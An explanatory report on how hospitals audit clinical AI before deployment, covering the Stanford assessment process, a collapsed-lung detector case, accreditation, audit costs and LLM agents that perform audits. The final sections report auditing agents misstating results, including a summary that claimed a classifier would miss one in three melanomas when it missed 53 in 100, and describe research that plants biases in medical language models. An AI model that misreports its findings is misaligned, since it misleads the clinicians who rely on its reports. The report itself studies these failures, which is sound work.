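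The ethics team interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff, about seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm, and patients' autonomy. Questions include who is responsible for the model's performance after deployment and what patients should know about it. For a model meant to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients, the team noted that it had been trained on data from people who had come to the emergency department. It might therefore direct nurses' attention to patients who already tend to seek care.

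Callahan and colleagues report six completed first-stage assessments. Two of the six tools moved into planning and implementation:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Projected finances | Moved ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Self-sustaining | No |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
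| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Detecting a severe type of heart attack | 150 | Needs outside support | No |

The heart attack tool would have helped too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer tool required full-time nurses to contact patients, and the proposal covered only three types of cancer. The calcium tool would have paid for itself, but it was unclear who would follow up on its scores, which may be why it had not moved ahead.

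Stanford's leaders say that a tool doesn't have to pay for itself to be approved, yet none of the three that needed outside support moved ahead. One of the tools that did move ahead could raise patients' bills. With only six tools, this is weak evidence of a preference for profitable AI, but a hospital that copies the process should watch for that preference. Only one tool had gone through all three stages, so the results also can't show whether the simulations predicted real benefits.

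The team changed the process over these six assessments, adding a briefing beforehand and a debriefing afterwards, extending APLUS to more kinds of tool and rearranging its reports. It also did a shorter, ethics-only assessment of a GPT-4 tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Other hospitals can get APLUS as software, but they have to do the rest of the first stage themselves, using interview guides and playbooks.

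### The decision record

When the tests and the silent trial are finished, the hospital should write down what it decided and why, so that someone who wasn't at the meeting can understand the decision a year later. The record starts with the model's version, its threshold and its intended use. Next come the results, set against limits that the hospital fixed before the trial began. For the detector, they might look like this after 46 days:

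| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible films that reached the detector | At least 99% | 99.4% | 99.2% to 99.6% | Pass |
| Flags per day | At most 10 | 7.3 | 6.6 to 8.2 | Pass |
| Sensitivity, all collapsed lungs | At least 0.80 | 0.90 (90 of 100) | 0.83 to 0.94 | Pass |
| Sensitivity, films without a chest drain | At least 0.75 | 0.825 (33 of 40) | 0.68 to 0.91 | Inconclusive |

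As in RISED, a measure passes only if its whole interval is within the limit. The rest of the record could read:

- **Unresolved failure modes.** The detector missed 9 of 30 collapses with air at the very top of the lung. Nobody yet knows whether this is because they were small.
- **Restrictions on use.** Staff use the flags only to reorder the reading list. A radiologist reads every film, and nobody treats the absence of a flag as a normal result. Intensive care does not use the detector.
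- **Who can switch it off.** The radiologist on duty can suspend the detector, and when nobody is on duty, the on-call radiologist can. Only the hospital's AI committee can turn it back on.
- **Monitoring.** The imaging department counts the films received from each room every day and checks the share flagged on each machine every week. A panel reviews a sample of unflagged films every three months. Any new version of the software goes back into a silent trial.

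The inconclusive result is the hardest part of the decision. The observed sensitivity of 0.825 is above the 0.75 limit, but the true figure could be as low as 0.68, and patients without a drain are the ones the detector is meant to help. If it kept finding 82.5% of these collapses, the hospital would need about 130 cases, rather than the current 40, to bring the whole interval above 0.75. Collecting the other 90 would take about 100 days.

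The hospital could get an answer faster from archived films, because the open question is the detector's accuracy and not whether films arrive. The panel could confirm 90 older cases in a few weeks, although a search of old reports would leave out collapses that the radiologists missed. Either way, the hospital should set the number of cases in advance. If it recalculated every week and stopped at the first passing result, it would be more likely to approve a detector that fell short.

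Meanwhile, the hospital could reasonably start using the detector to reorder the reading list. Moving seven films a day to the front delays the other hundred or so only slightly, so a collapse the detector misses would wait little longer than it does now. Using the detector to page a surgeon, or treating unflagged films as clear, would be much harder to justify. If the hospital does start, the record should state who accepted the risk and when the permission expires. Lowering the limit to 0.65 after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of having a limit.

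### What accreditors ask of hospitals

US accreditors have begun to ask hospitals for much of what such a record contains. In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved formal guidance on imaging AI, which it calls a practice parameter. According to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), imaging departments should set up a governance group, list every AI tool with its version and intended use, test each one locally before deployment, watch for declining performance, and set rules for when to stop using a tool.

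The ACR announced an accreditation programme on 1 December 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at governance, security, technical integration, local testing, staff training and monitoring. The programme also covers some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

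The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which covers collapsed lungs among other conditions. A language model extracts findings from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares them with the AI's output. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures and look into the disagreements. This is cheap, but it has the weaknesses of any labels taken from reports. Once a detector is live, seeing its flag may also lead a radiologist to agree with it, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

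The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published the guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, the guidance recommends that hospitals request the vendor's model card and bias data, test on local data and repeat their bias checks regularly. Model cards will probably be harder to get once the federal disclosure rule ends.

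In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification based on similar principles. The program does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a detector that misses half of collapsed lungs, though it should be more likely to discover the problem. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn the certification. CHAI has published playbooks to help others prepare. The law firm Hooper Lundy says they cover topics including risk assessments and vendor oversight.

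URAC, another American accreditor, has its own programme for health care AI. The first three organisations to pass were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

### ECRI's work with the FDA

Hospitals have had few ways to learn how a device performs elsewhere after deployment. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a November talk by Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical devices. He said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable or budget. Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026) reported in August that ECRI's network for reporting medical device problems now also accepts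 reports of AI errors. Some reports have started to come in.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray and still not know how often that clinician catches the AI's serious mistakes. The hypothetical hospital relies on such a rule, and its radiologists would dismiss more than five false alarms a day. It could have the panel re-read a sample of the dismissed flags each month to check whether radiologists had begun to dismiss real collapses too.

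## What an audit costs, and why each one is built anew

Auditing a model like the collapsed-lung detector requires work from engineers, analysts and radiologists, as well as months of waiting. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report doing at least some testing, but surveys contain little information about how thorough that testing is.

### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association sends every US hospital a yearly survey on its information technology. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system:

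| | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they had not checked accuracy at all. But the person answering was typically the chief information officer, and about one in seven didn't know.

Figures from the 2023 survey often sound worse. Nong and colleagues' 2025 analysis in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Chang and colleagues' figures for the same year are 80% and 73% counting hospitals that tested any of their models, and 63% and 44% counting only those that tested most of them. Nong and colleagues probably used the stricter count, so hospitals in the other 39% may still have tested some of their models.

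Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins, at those in health systems and at those that built their own models. Healthcare Dive quotes the study's warning of a "growing digital divide". The 2024 figures support this. They appear to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models:

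| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share that checked accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in a system and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which lets a hospital count a test that another hospital in its system ran. The survey also covers only models whose output appears in the health record, so it probably misses many tools that read X-rays.

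The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, ran a smaller survey on how health systems test AI with the research firm KLAS and published the results in August 2026. UPMC reports that 92% of organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them and that 44% had a dedicated testing environment. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, gives the sample as 27 health systems, while Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives it as 25 executives. Probably 27 systems took part, and only the 25 that used outside AI answered the questions about testing. This would match Pennic's report that 93% had deployed outside AI, since 25 of 27 is 93%. The 44% would then be 11 of 25. Even if these systems were a random sample, the true share with a dedicated environment could be anywhere from 27% to 63%.

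Some of the organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others ran a limited pilot or compared the AI's output with a person's work. Pennic also reports that 17 respondents relied on manual workarounds or spreadsheets and that 14 had inconsistent definitions across teams, though these answers seem to concern data in general rather than only AI testing. UPMC has a stake in the subject because it built a testing platform called Ahavi. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), the web page that offers the survey report, also invites readers to contact the Ahavi team.

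Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, was much less optimistic about hospitals' ability to test. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I do not believe there's a single health system" in the United States that can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He may have been exaggerating, but his view is compatible with the surveys, because a hospital that compared 20 alerts with patients' charts could truthfully report that it had evaluated the model's accuracy.

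### What the published cost figures measure

The best-known cost estimate is "over $200,000" to integrate one AI model into a workflow, which appears in Callahan and colleagues' account of Stanford's FURM assessments, later published in *NEJM Catalyst*. They cite Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) for the figure. That paper, *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, reports that Duke University's health system spent $217,138 to validate a tool and integrate it into clinical work. The tool identifies patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in Health Care*, round the sum to $220,000 and include development in what it covered.

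The figure therefore covers much more than an audit, and it comes from one tool at one academic centre about a decade ago. But Ferrum Health, which sells AI governance software, uses it in marketing. The company's online calculator, *Explore your AI Deployment Cost*, uses $202,000 per model and cites *NEJM Catalyst* as having validated that number. It also assumes that 52% of pilots fail without such software, which raises the cost of each successful deployment to $421,000.

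The Digital Medicine Society's sample budget for a hypothetical sepsis tool totals at least $800,000 in the first year. It includes $200,000 for integration, $120,000 for preparing data and $180,000 for specialist staff, but has no separate line for local testing.

No hospital appears to have published a measured dollar cost for a complete pre-deployment audit. The closest available figure is a count of hours at Stanford. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that predict a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors use them to decide whom to talk to about end-of-life care. The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, so that they did not have to wait for deaths.

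They audited the models in three settings, and the work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over 8 to 10 months. Scientific American later reported this as 115 hours to audit two models, but the total for all three settings was 344 hours. Primary care took the longest:

| Task in primary care | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Calculating the sample size | 25 |
| Extracting the model's predictions | 1 |
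| Getting ethics approval to link patients with doctors | 9 |
| Writing to doctors to request labels | 25 |
| Organising chocolates for the doctors | 26 |
| Doctors' answers, and recording them | 9 |
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Presenting the results and surveying the decision makers | 9 |
| **Total** | **145** |

Organising the chocolates took four times as long as the doctors' answers, which took about a minute each. The effort may have helped, since doctors returned 89% of the labels requested. Lu and colleagues estimate that 40 of the average 115 hours went on reworking code and slides, so a repeat might take 75 hours.

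The audit was useful because it showed that, in inpatient oncology, Epic's model flagged none of the 13 Hispanic men with race recorded as "Other" whom doctors considered at high risk. But the audit's hours don't include a silent trial, and labelling X-rays would take longer than answering one question about a familiar patient.

Callahan and colleagues write that Stanford's data science team can complete one FURM assessment a month, counting each of the three stages as an assessment. To do this, the team would need to have two under way at a time, each taking about two months. At that rate, the team could take at most four models a year through all three stages.

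### A labour ledger for the collapsed-lung detector

The hypothetical hospital can estimate its own costs from the audit described so far. Only the 48 hours for the main analysis come from a measured audit. The other inputs are assumptions that a hospital should replace with its own:

- **Data extraction.** An engineer spends 80 hours finding films and reports in the archive, removing patients' names and recording which machine took each film.
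- **Labelling.** Two radiologists read the enriched test set of 500 films, plus 100 films for checking a suspected failure mode. Each reading takes two minutes. A third radiologist settles disagreements on 10% of the films.
- **Running the model.** Connecting to the vendor's test copy and submitting the original and altered films takes 30 hours.
- **Analysis.** The main results take 48 hours, the average in Lu and colleagues' audit. Stress tests and the search for hidden subgroups take another 40.
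- **Silent trial.** Setting up the connection takes 60 hours, and checking it takes half an hour a day for 46 days. One radiologist reviews about 250 flags that the original reports don't support. The panel reads about 750 films, made up of every film that the detector or the report called positive and 400 others.
- **Review meetings.** Six people, two of them radiologists, hold six meetings of 90 minutes.
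- **Pay.** An hour costs $250 for a radiologist and $100 for anyone else.

The table also gives estimated costs for auditing a new version of the detector, or a different vendor's model that looks for another condition on the same X-rays. For a new version, the hospital reuses its test set and adds 100 recent films. This audit takes 5 hours for extraction, 10 for running the model, 10 for reconnecting the silent trial, and two meetings. An audit for another condition requires new labels, 30 hours each for extraction, running the model and connecting the trial, and all six meetings. In both cases, existing code halves the analysis time, and the silent trial produces as many flags as it did in the original audit.

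| Person-hours | First audit | New version | Another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 80 | 5 | 30 |
| Labelling the test set | 42 | 7 | 42 |
| Running the model | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Analysis | 88 | 44 | 44 |
| Silent trial: technical work | 83 | 33 | 53 |
| Silent trial: radiologists' reading | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Review meetings | 54 | 18 | 54 |
| **Total hours** | **438** | **178** | **314** |
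| **Total cost** | **$62,000** | **$29,000** | **$50,000** |

The silent trial takes a third of the hours in the first audit and more than half the hours in the audit of a new version. Radiologists work 28% of the hours in the first audit but account for about half its cost.

The total cost depends most on how the hospital chooses its films. If the panel read 5,000 random films instead of the 500 in the enriched set, labelling would take another 315 hours and the cost would rise to about $141,000. If each reading took four minutes instead of two, the original cost would rise by about $26,000.

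These totals leave out the licence, any fee for the test copy, contract negotiations, staff training and monitoring after launch. They also depend little on the hospital's size. An audit costing $62,000 comes to $1.55 for each of the 40,000 chest films the hospital takes in a year. A hospital that takes 4,000 films a year would pay at least $15.50 per film, and its silent trial would need about 15 months to collect 100 cases of collapsed lung. This may partly explain why independent hospitals test less.

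### Why the next hospital starts again

A second hospital that buys the same detector will probably repeat most of this work. Sendak, Balu and Schulman estimated that developing and validating Duke's kidney tool again in every US multi-hospital system would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times what Duke spent.

**Local data formats** account for much of the extraction work. Hospitals use different names for the same scan, test or drug, and the names change. Sendak and colleagues note that a new blood analyser or set of standard orders can cause errors in a model's inputs. Even matching the names may not be enough. They cite researchers who tested a model for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, at two academic hospitals. Some of the strongest risk factors at one hospital were protective at the other, perhaps because the hospitals treated patients or recorded care differently.

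**Labels don't transfer** between hospitals because they describe particular patients. If privacy rules allowed, a hospital could borrow another's labelled films, but the results would describe the other hospital's patients and machines. Labels can also differ within one health system. Stanford's doctors considered a two-year period in primary care and a one-year period in the hospital, so the auditors couldn't simply pool the doctors' answers.

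**Closed vendor software** can make it hard to get a model's past outputs. Epic's end-of-life model scored Stanford's patients every day, but Lu and colleagues could not retrieve the old scores. They had to rely on a single extract for each setting, made by an employee with special access. The oncology extract dated from June 2021, while the doctors' labels ran from August 2021 to March 2022. Some labels were therefore nine months newer than the scores they were meant to check, and the analysis of Epic's model excluded 52 of the 202 usable labels. Many hospitals could have this problem, because 80% of those that use predictive AI get at least some of it from their record vendor. Some executives in the UPMC survey also said that AI built into a vendor's platform was difficult to test.

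**Contract terms** could limit how many cases a hospital may submit or prevent it from publishing the results. There seems to be no published count of clinical AI contracts with such terms, so it is hard to say how much repeated work they cause.

**There is no agreement on what an audit should test.** Lu and colleagues counted at least 15 guidelines on what to report about a clinical model, and found that developers often left out many of the recommended items. Respondents to the UPMC survey also had no strong consensus on how to measure success. If one hospital reports an AUROC on all its films and another reports sensitivity on films without a chest drain, a third hospital can't combine their results. The end of the federal disclosure rule will make this worse, since hospitals will no longer start from the same 31 facts about a tool.

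**Hospitals rarely share their results.** Callahan and colleagues published their templates and a sample report on the tool for narrowed leg arteries. But the templates are marked "not for public release", and the sample report has letters in place of the financial projections and the number of patients flagged. Another hospital could copy the method but would have to produce its own results. A hospital that finds a serious fault may also have little to gain from publishing it, especially if it depends on the vendor for other software.

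### What software could remove

Software could do most of the technical work in the ledger. It could calculate the sample size, submit the films, compare patient groups, run the stress tests and count the films that arrive each day. If it removed three quarters of the hours for data extraction, running the model, analysis and the technical side of the silent trial, the first audit would take 227 hours instead of 438. The cost would fall by only a third, to about $41,000, because the radiologists would still have to read the films.

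Data extraction would be the hardest of these tasks to automate. Lu and colleagues could refine their searches quickly because Stanford had already converted its patient data to OMOP, a common format for health records. A hospital that hadn't would have to convert its data first, or pay someone to match its local names to those the software expects.

Software can reduce the number of films radiologists need to read, as the enriched sample does, but it can't replace their judgement entirely. If another AI labelled the films, it might make the same mistakes as the detector, and someone would have to check for that. Clinicians also have to decide how much harm a missed collapse does compared with a false alarm. Auditors would still have to persuade the vendor to provide a test copy and wait for 100 patients with collapsed lungs to arrive.

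### The dispute over shared testing laboratories

Testing each model once, at a laboratory that serves many hospitals, would also reduce repetition. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) support a national network of such laboratories, which could gradually give way to shared software that hospitals run themselves. Workshop slides from April 2025 on the website of Norway's national health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, list validation in every hospital, regional or national validation, and benchmarking studies as ways to produce evidence.

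If 50 hospitals each labelled 600 films for the same detector, their radiologists would spend a total of 2,100 hours on it. A laboratory could instead have 5,000 films read once for all of them in 350 hours, including 1,000 that show a collapsed lung. A patient group that makes up a tenth of the positives would then contribute 100 films, enough for a useful estimate of the detector's sensitivity in that group. Few hospitals could produce that estimate alone. The laboratory could also employ the specialists that small hospitals lack.

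The main objection is that a model that passes at the laboratory can still fail at the hospital. A laboratory without images from Philips machines, for example, would have missed the problem in the Swiss mammography study. A laboratory's data would probably come mostly from large academic hospitals, which have the staff to prepare it, so its results might be least reliable for the small hospitals that need them most. Jain and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that a tool can only be evaluated within its workflow at the place where staff will use it. A certificate could still do harm if hospitals treated it as a reason to skip their own evaluation.

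If vendors pay for the tests, a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers, and small vendors may be unable to afford the fee. If hospitals pay, those with the least money may go without them. Public funding would avoid these problems but would need a lasting budget. Vendors could also learn to do well on the laboratory's films by submitting version after version, unless the laboratory replaced the films regularly.

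Many potential operators have other interests too. An academic hospital may develop models that compete with those it tests, or invest in the companies that make them. Some supporters of shared testing stand to benefit from it. Callahan and colleagues offered Stanford's services to the proposed network, and Jain and colleagues' paper had two lead authors, one of whom worked at Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a laboratory would be easier to trust if it had to disclose who paid for each test and publish failures as well as passes.

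Dividing the work seems more sensible than choosing one approach. The laboratory could look for shortcuts, run stress tests and measure performance in small patient groups, while each hospital checked its own data feed, threshold and workflow. If the hypothetical hospital trusted the laboratory enough to skip its own test on archived films, it would still need the silent trial, the main analysis and the meetings, which come to 246 hours and about $36,000. The hospital would save money only if its share of the laboratory's fee were below about $25,000.

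## Language-model agents that carry out the audit

A language-model agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and choose its next step. Such an agent could take over some of the technical work in an audit. Kuhn and Buettner built one called ModelAuditor because they consider current auditing slow, expensive and too specialised for most practitioners. It audits an image classifier in 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop, for about $0.50 in language-model fees. They ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, but users can substitute another language model.

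### How ModelAuditor works

The user starts the program from a command line and supplies a trained model and a set of labelled images. The audit has five steps:

1. **Questions.** The agent asks about the task, such as how rare the condition is and whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. It also asks about the equipment, lighting, file compression and patients at the place of use.
2. **Choice of measures.** Two copies of the language model, called sub-agents, each propose performance measures and comment on the other's list until they settle on one. Their instructions include a short version of the *Metrics Reloaded* guidance.
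3. **Choice of alterations.** The sub-agents debate again, this time over which of 22 image alterations to test and how strong to make them. In one debate, a sub-agent proposed JPEG compression down to a quality of 65 out of 100. The other replied that the user had described the images as similar in quality, and they settled on 85 to 95.
4. **Tests.** An ordinary program alters a 10% sample of the images, runs the model on them and calculates the measures.
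5. **Report.** The agent describes where the model fails, what this could mean in practice and which alterations to add to the training images. The user can then ask it questions.

Because an ordinary program does the calculations, the language model doesn't have to produce the numbers itself, although it can still misreport them.

The 10% sample is too small for many medical tasks. The hypothetical hospital's test set has 100 films with a collapsed lung, so the sample would contain only about 10, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The hospital could use a larger sample, but the agent's instructions don't require confidence intervals in the report, so an inexperienced user might not see the need for one.

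All 22 alterations change the pixels of the whole image or of a random part of it. Three of them (hue, saturation and conversion to greyscale) would not change an ordinary X-ray. None targets a feature such as a chest drain, so the audit would probably miss a detector's reliance on drains. Kuhn and Buettner mention stain-mixing as an alteration for tissue slides, but it isn't among the 22 in their published instructions.

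### The melanoma audit

Kuhn and Buettner first tried ModelAuditor on a melanoma classifier that had performed very well in a 2020 competition. They told the agent that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. It found three weaknesses:

- **Lighting.** Sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47 with modest changes in brightness.
- **Framing.** The classifier did best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged, which is often not the case in clinic photographs.
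- **Overconfidence.** The expected calibration error was 0.11, which means that the classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

They then tested the classifier on Fitzpatrick17, a collection of skin photographs with uneven lighting, off-centre lesions and distracting backgrounds. Its AUROC was more than 15% lower on these photographs. This fits the agent's findings, but the photographs differ from the training images in several ways at once, so the drop doesn't show how much lighting or framing contributed.

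The agent's written summary contained a serious error. It told the user that under typical clinic lighting the classifier "would miss every third melanoma", but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss 53 of every 100. Kuhn and Buettner repeat the one-in-three figure in their own account.

The summary also puts too much weight on lighting. The classifier missed 41 of every 100 melanomas at the original brightness, and changing the brightness made it miss another 12. A clinic that read only the summary might buy better lamps when it first needed to lower the operating threshold or switch classifiers.

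### The retraining experiments

To test the agent's advice, Kuhn and Buettner trained four standard neural networks in three ways. One version learned from unaltered images. Another used AutoAugment, a general set of alterations developed on everyday photographs. The third used the alterations ModelAuditor recommended. They trained each version three times and tested it on images from a new source:

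- **Tissue slides.** The networks looked for cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using the Camelyon17 collection. The test slides came from a hospital that had supplied no training data.
- **Chest radiographs.** The networks learned to recognise 14 findings from CheXpert films. The test films came from ChestX-ray14, a separate collection with different scanners and a different mix of diseases.
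- **Skin images.** The networks learned from Viennese images in the HAM10000 collection and were then tested on images from an Australian practice.

The table gives averages across the four networks, calculated from the published results:

| Test images | Measure | Unaltered | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Balanced accuracy | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Chest radiographs | AUROC | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
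| Skin images | AUROC | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

ModelAuditor's advice clearly beat training on unaltered images. Its lead over AutoAugment was large only for skin images, where AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse. On chest radiographs, the lead was so small for every network that it could easily be due to chance.

Kuhn and Buettner state that the advice recovers 15–25% of the performance lost when a model moves to new data. Their detailed results don't support that range as a general figure:

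- **Tissue slides.** Networks trained on unaltered images averaged 98.8% on slides from familiar sources and 86.1% at the new hospital. Raising the second figure to 93.7% recovers about 60% of the loss, much more than they claim.
- **Chest radiographs.** The gap between familiar and new films shrank by 23%, from 0.039 to 0.030, but AutoAugment shrank it by the same amount.
- **Skin images.** There are no results for familiar images, so nobody can calculate the loss.

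The range may instead combine two best cases. One network gained almost 15 percentage points on tissue slides, and another reduced its Brier score (the squared error of its predicted probabilities) by about 24% on skin images.

These experiments also evaluate the advice more than the audit's contribution to it. A language model might recommend colour changes without running any tests, because its training data included the fact that laboratories stain tissue differently. To find out whether the tests helped, researchers would have to compare the advice with suggestions made without the tests, either by the same language model or by a pathologist.

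The most worrying result came from a repeat audit, in which a fresh copy of the agent examined one of the tissue networks after retraining and concluded that it would "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network's balanced accuracy was 98.1% on familiar slides but 88.4% at the new hospital, so its error rate there was about six times as high. Kuhn and Buettner count the repeat audit as a success because retraining had raised accuracy at the new hospital from 73.8%. But a hospital that relied on the agent's conclusion would not have expected such a drop. The network had just trained on alterations chosen by the same tool, so doing well on similar ones was weak evidence that it would do well at a new hospital.

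### What ModelAuditor leaves to the hospital

A hospital that buys a closed product can't retrain it, so it can't make most of the repairs ModelAuditor suggests. It could still change how it uses the model or ask the vendor for a fix. ModelAuditor also needs a model it can run. If the vendor offers only a service that accepts films and returns scores, an engineer would have to connect ModelAuditor to that service.

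The $0.50 also leaves out the cost of collecting and labelling images. Analysis accounted for 88 of the 438 hours in the hypothetical hospital's first audit. Even if ModelAuditor did all the analysis for free, the cost of the audit would fall only from $62,000 to about $53,000. The real saving would be smaller, because ModelAuditor doesn't compare patient groups or search for hidden ones.

Kuhn and Buettner report that the agent's choice of measures fully matched experts' choices in all three experiments. They checked this by manual review against the *Metrics Reloaded* checklist, but they don't report how many experts took part or whether those experts chose before seeing the agent's list. The agent's instructions contained rules from the same guidance, so the match mainly shows that the agent followed those rules.

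ModelAuditor wasn't tested with practitioners either, so we don't know whether radiologists or hospital IT staff would answer its questions correctly or notice an error like the one in the melanoma summary.

Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge different limits. ModelAuditor works only on images, and a weaker language model might make worse choices. No list of simulated changes can be complete, so hospitals still need to monitor the audited model in use. A newer language model would probably misinterpret its results less often, but it couldn't supply a hospital's missing labels.

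### Agents for security and fairness audits

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether agents can carry out a security audit from written instructions. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, patient data and a description of four tests, and had to write the code itself. The tests measure:

- how far the AUROC falls when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs
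- whether an attacker can work out which patients were in the training data
- how well calibrated the model is
- how far a patient's data must move towards those of a patient with the opposite outcome before the prediction flips

The agent combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Eniolade created six variants of the task, using two datasets and three kinds of prediction model. Three language models attempted each variant three times:

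| Language model | Fully successful runs | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

Claude needed about 25 minutes to complete all six variants. In five of its failed runs, GPT-4o stopped without submitting a report. In another, it submitted an empty file, and in the last, it combined the four results wrongly and reported a score of 35 instead of 57.

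The results are good evidence that agents can follow a detailed audit plan, but the instructions outlined each test step by step, so the agents didn't have to decide what to test. Each new clinical model would also need its own version of the task. Eniolade acknowledges both limits and notes that the study covered only fairly simple models for tabular data, whereas much of clinical AI uses deep neural networks.

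An agent that follows a plan perfectly will also reproduce the plan's flaws. Two of the prediction models received full scores for resisting deliberate changes to their inputs, but Eniolade points out that the attack may have been badly suited to that kind of model. The overall score also ignores accuracy, so a useless model that gave every patient the average risk would score close to 100.

In *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) automated an earlier step, the choice of patient groups and fairness measures, using colorectal cancer in people under 50 as their example. One agent searches 39 articles for groups who are diagnosed later or die sooner. A second agent uses those findings to recommend which attributes and measures to check.

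Ionescu and colleagues compared each agent's output with an expert-reviewed statement, using a score for similarity in meaning. With the largest of three language models, access to the articles raised the first agent's average from 0.79 to 0.83 but left the second agent's at 0.73. The score doesn't measure factual or clinical correctness, as they acknowledge. A claim that women have worse survival than men, for example, would probably score almost as well as the expert statement that women have better survival. The agents also never examined a clinical model or patient data, so an auditor would still have to run every comparison.

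### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how many faults an agent misses by giving it models with planted faults. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) did this with 130 models that recognise everyday objects. One bird detector gave lower scores unless there was a beach in the background. The agent creates and edits pictures to test possible explanations, then checks its conclusion on new pictures and starts again if the model doesn't respond as predicted. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents without this check.

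Another ten models each depended on two features. When a model needed both features to give a high score, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These figures are rough because there were only five models of each kind. Models of the second kind could easily arise in a hospital. If a collapsed-lung detector responded to either a chest drain or the label on portable films, an agent that stopped at the drain would miss the label.

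Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical language models. Some models favoured diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, while others favoured aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An agent then investigated 163 of these models. For each model, it began with ten sample answers, including three from cases that could trigger the bias, and could question the model for up to 15 turns.

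The agent identified the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, which matched how openly the models' written reasoning revealed each bias. When a model gave a biased answer, its reasoning relied explicitly on race 79% of the time, on gender 44% and on age 9%. The agent also stopped early. When it could only question the model, it used an average of 3.4 turns, although it was encouraged to use most or all of the turns available.

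Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. One tool alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. In one case, the altered model mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the patient's description. The agent then spent an entire investigation on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the patient's age.

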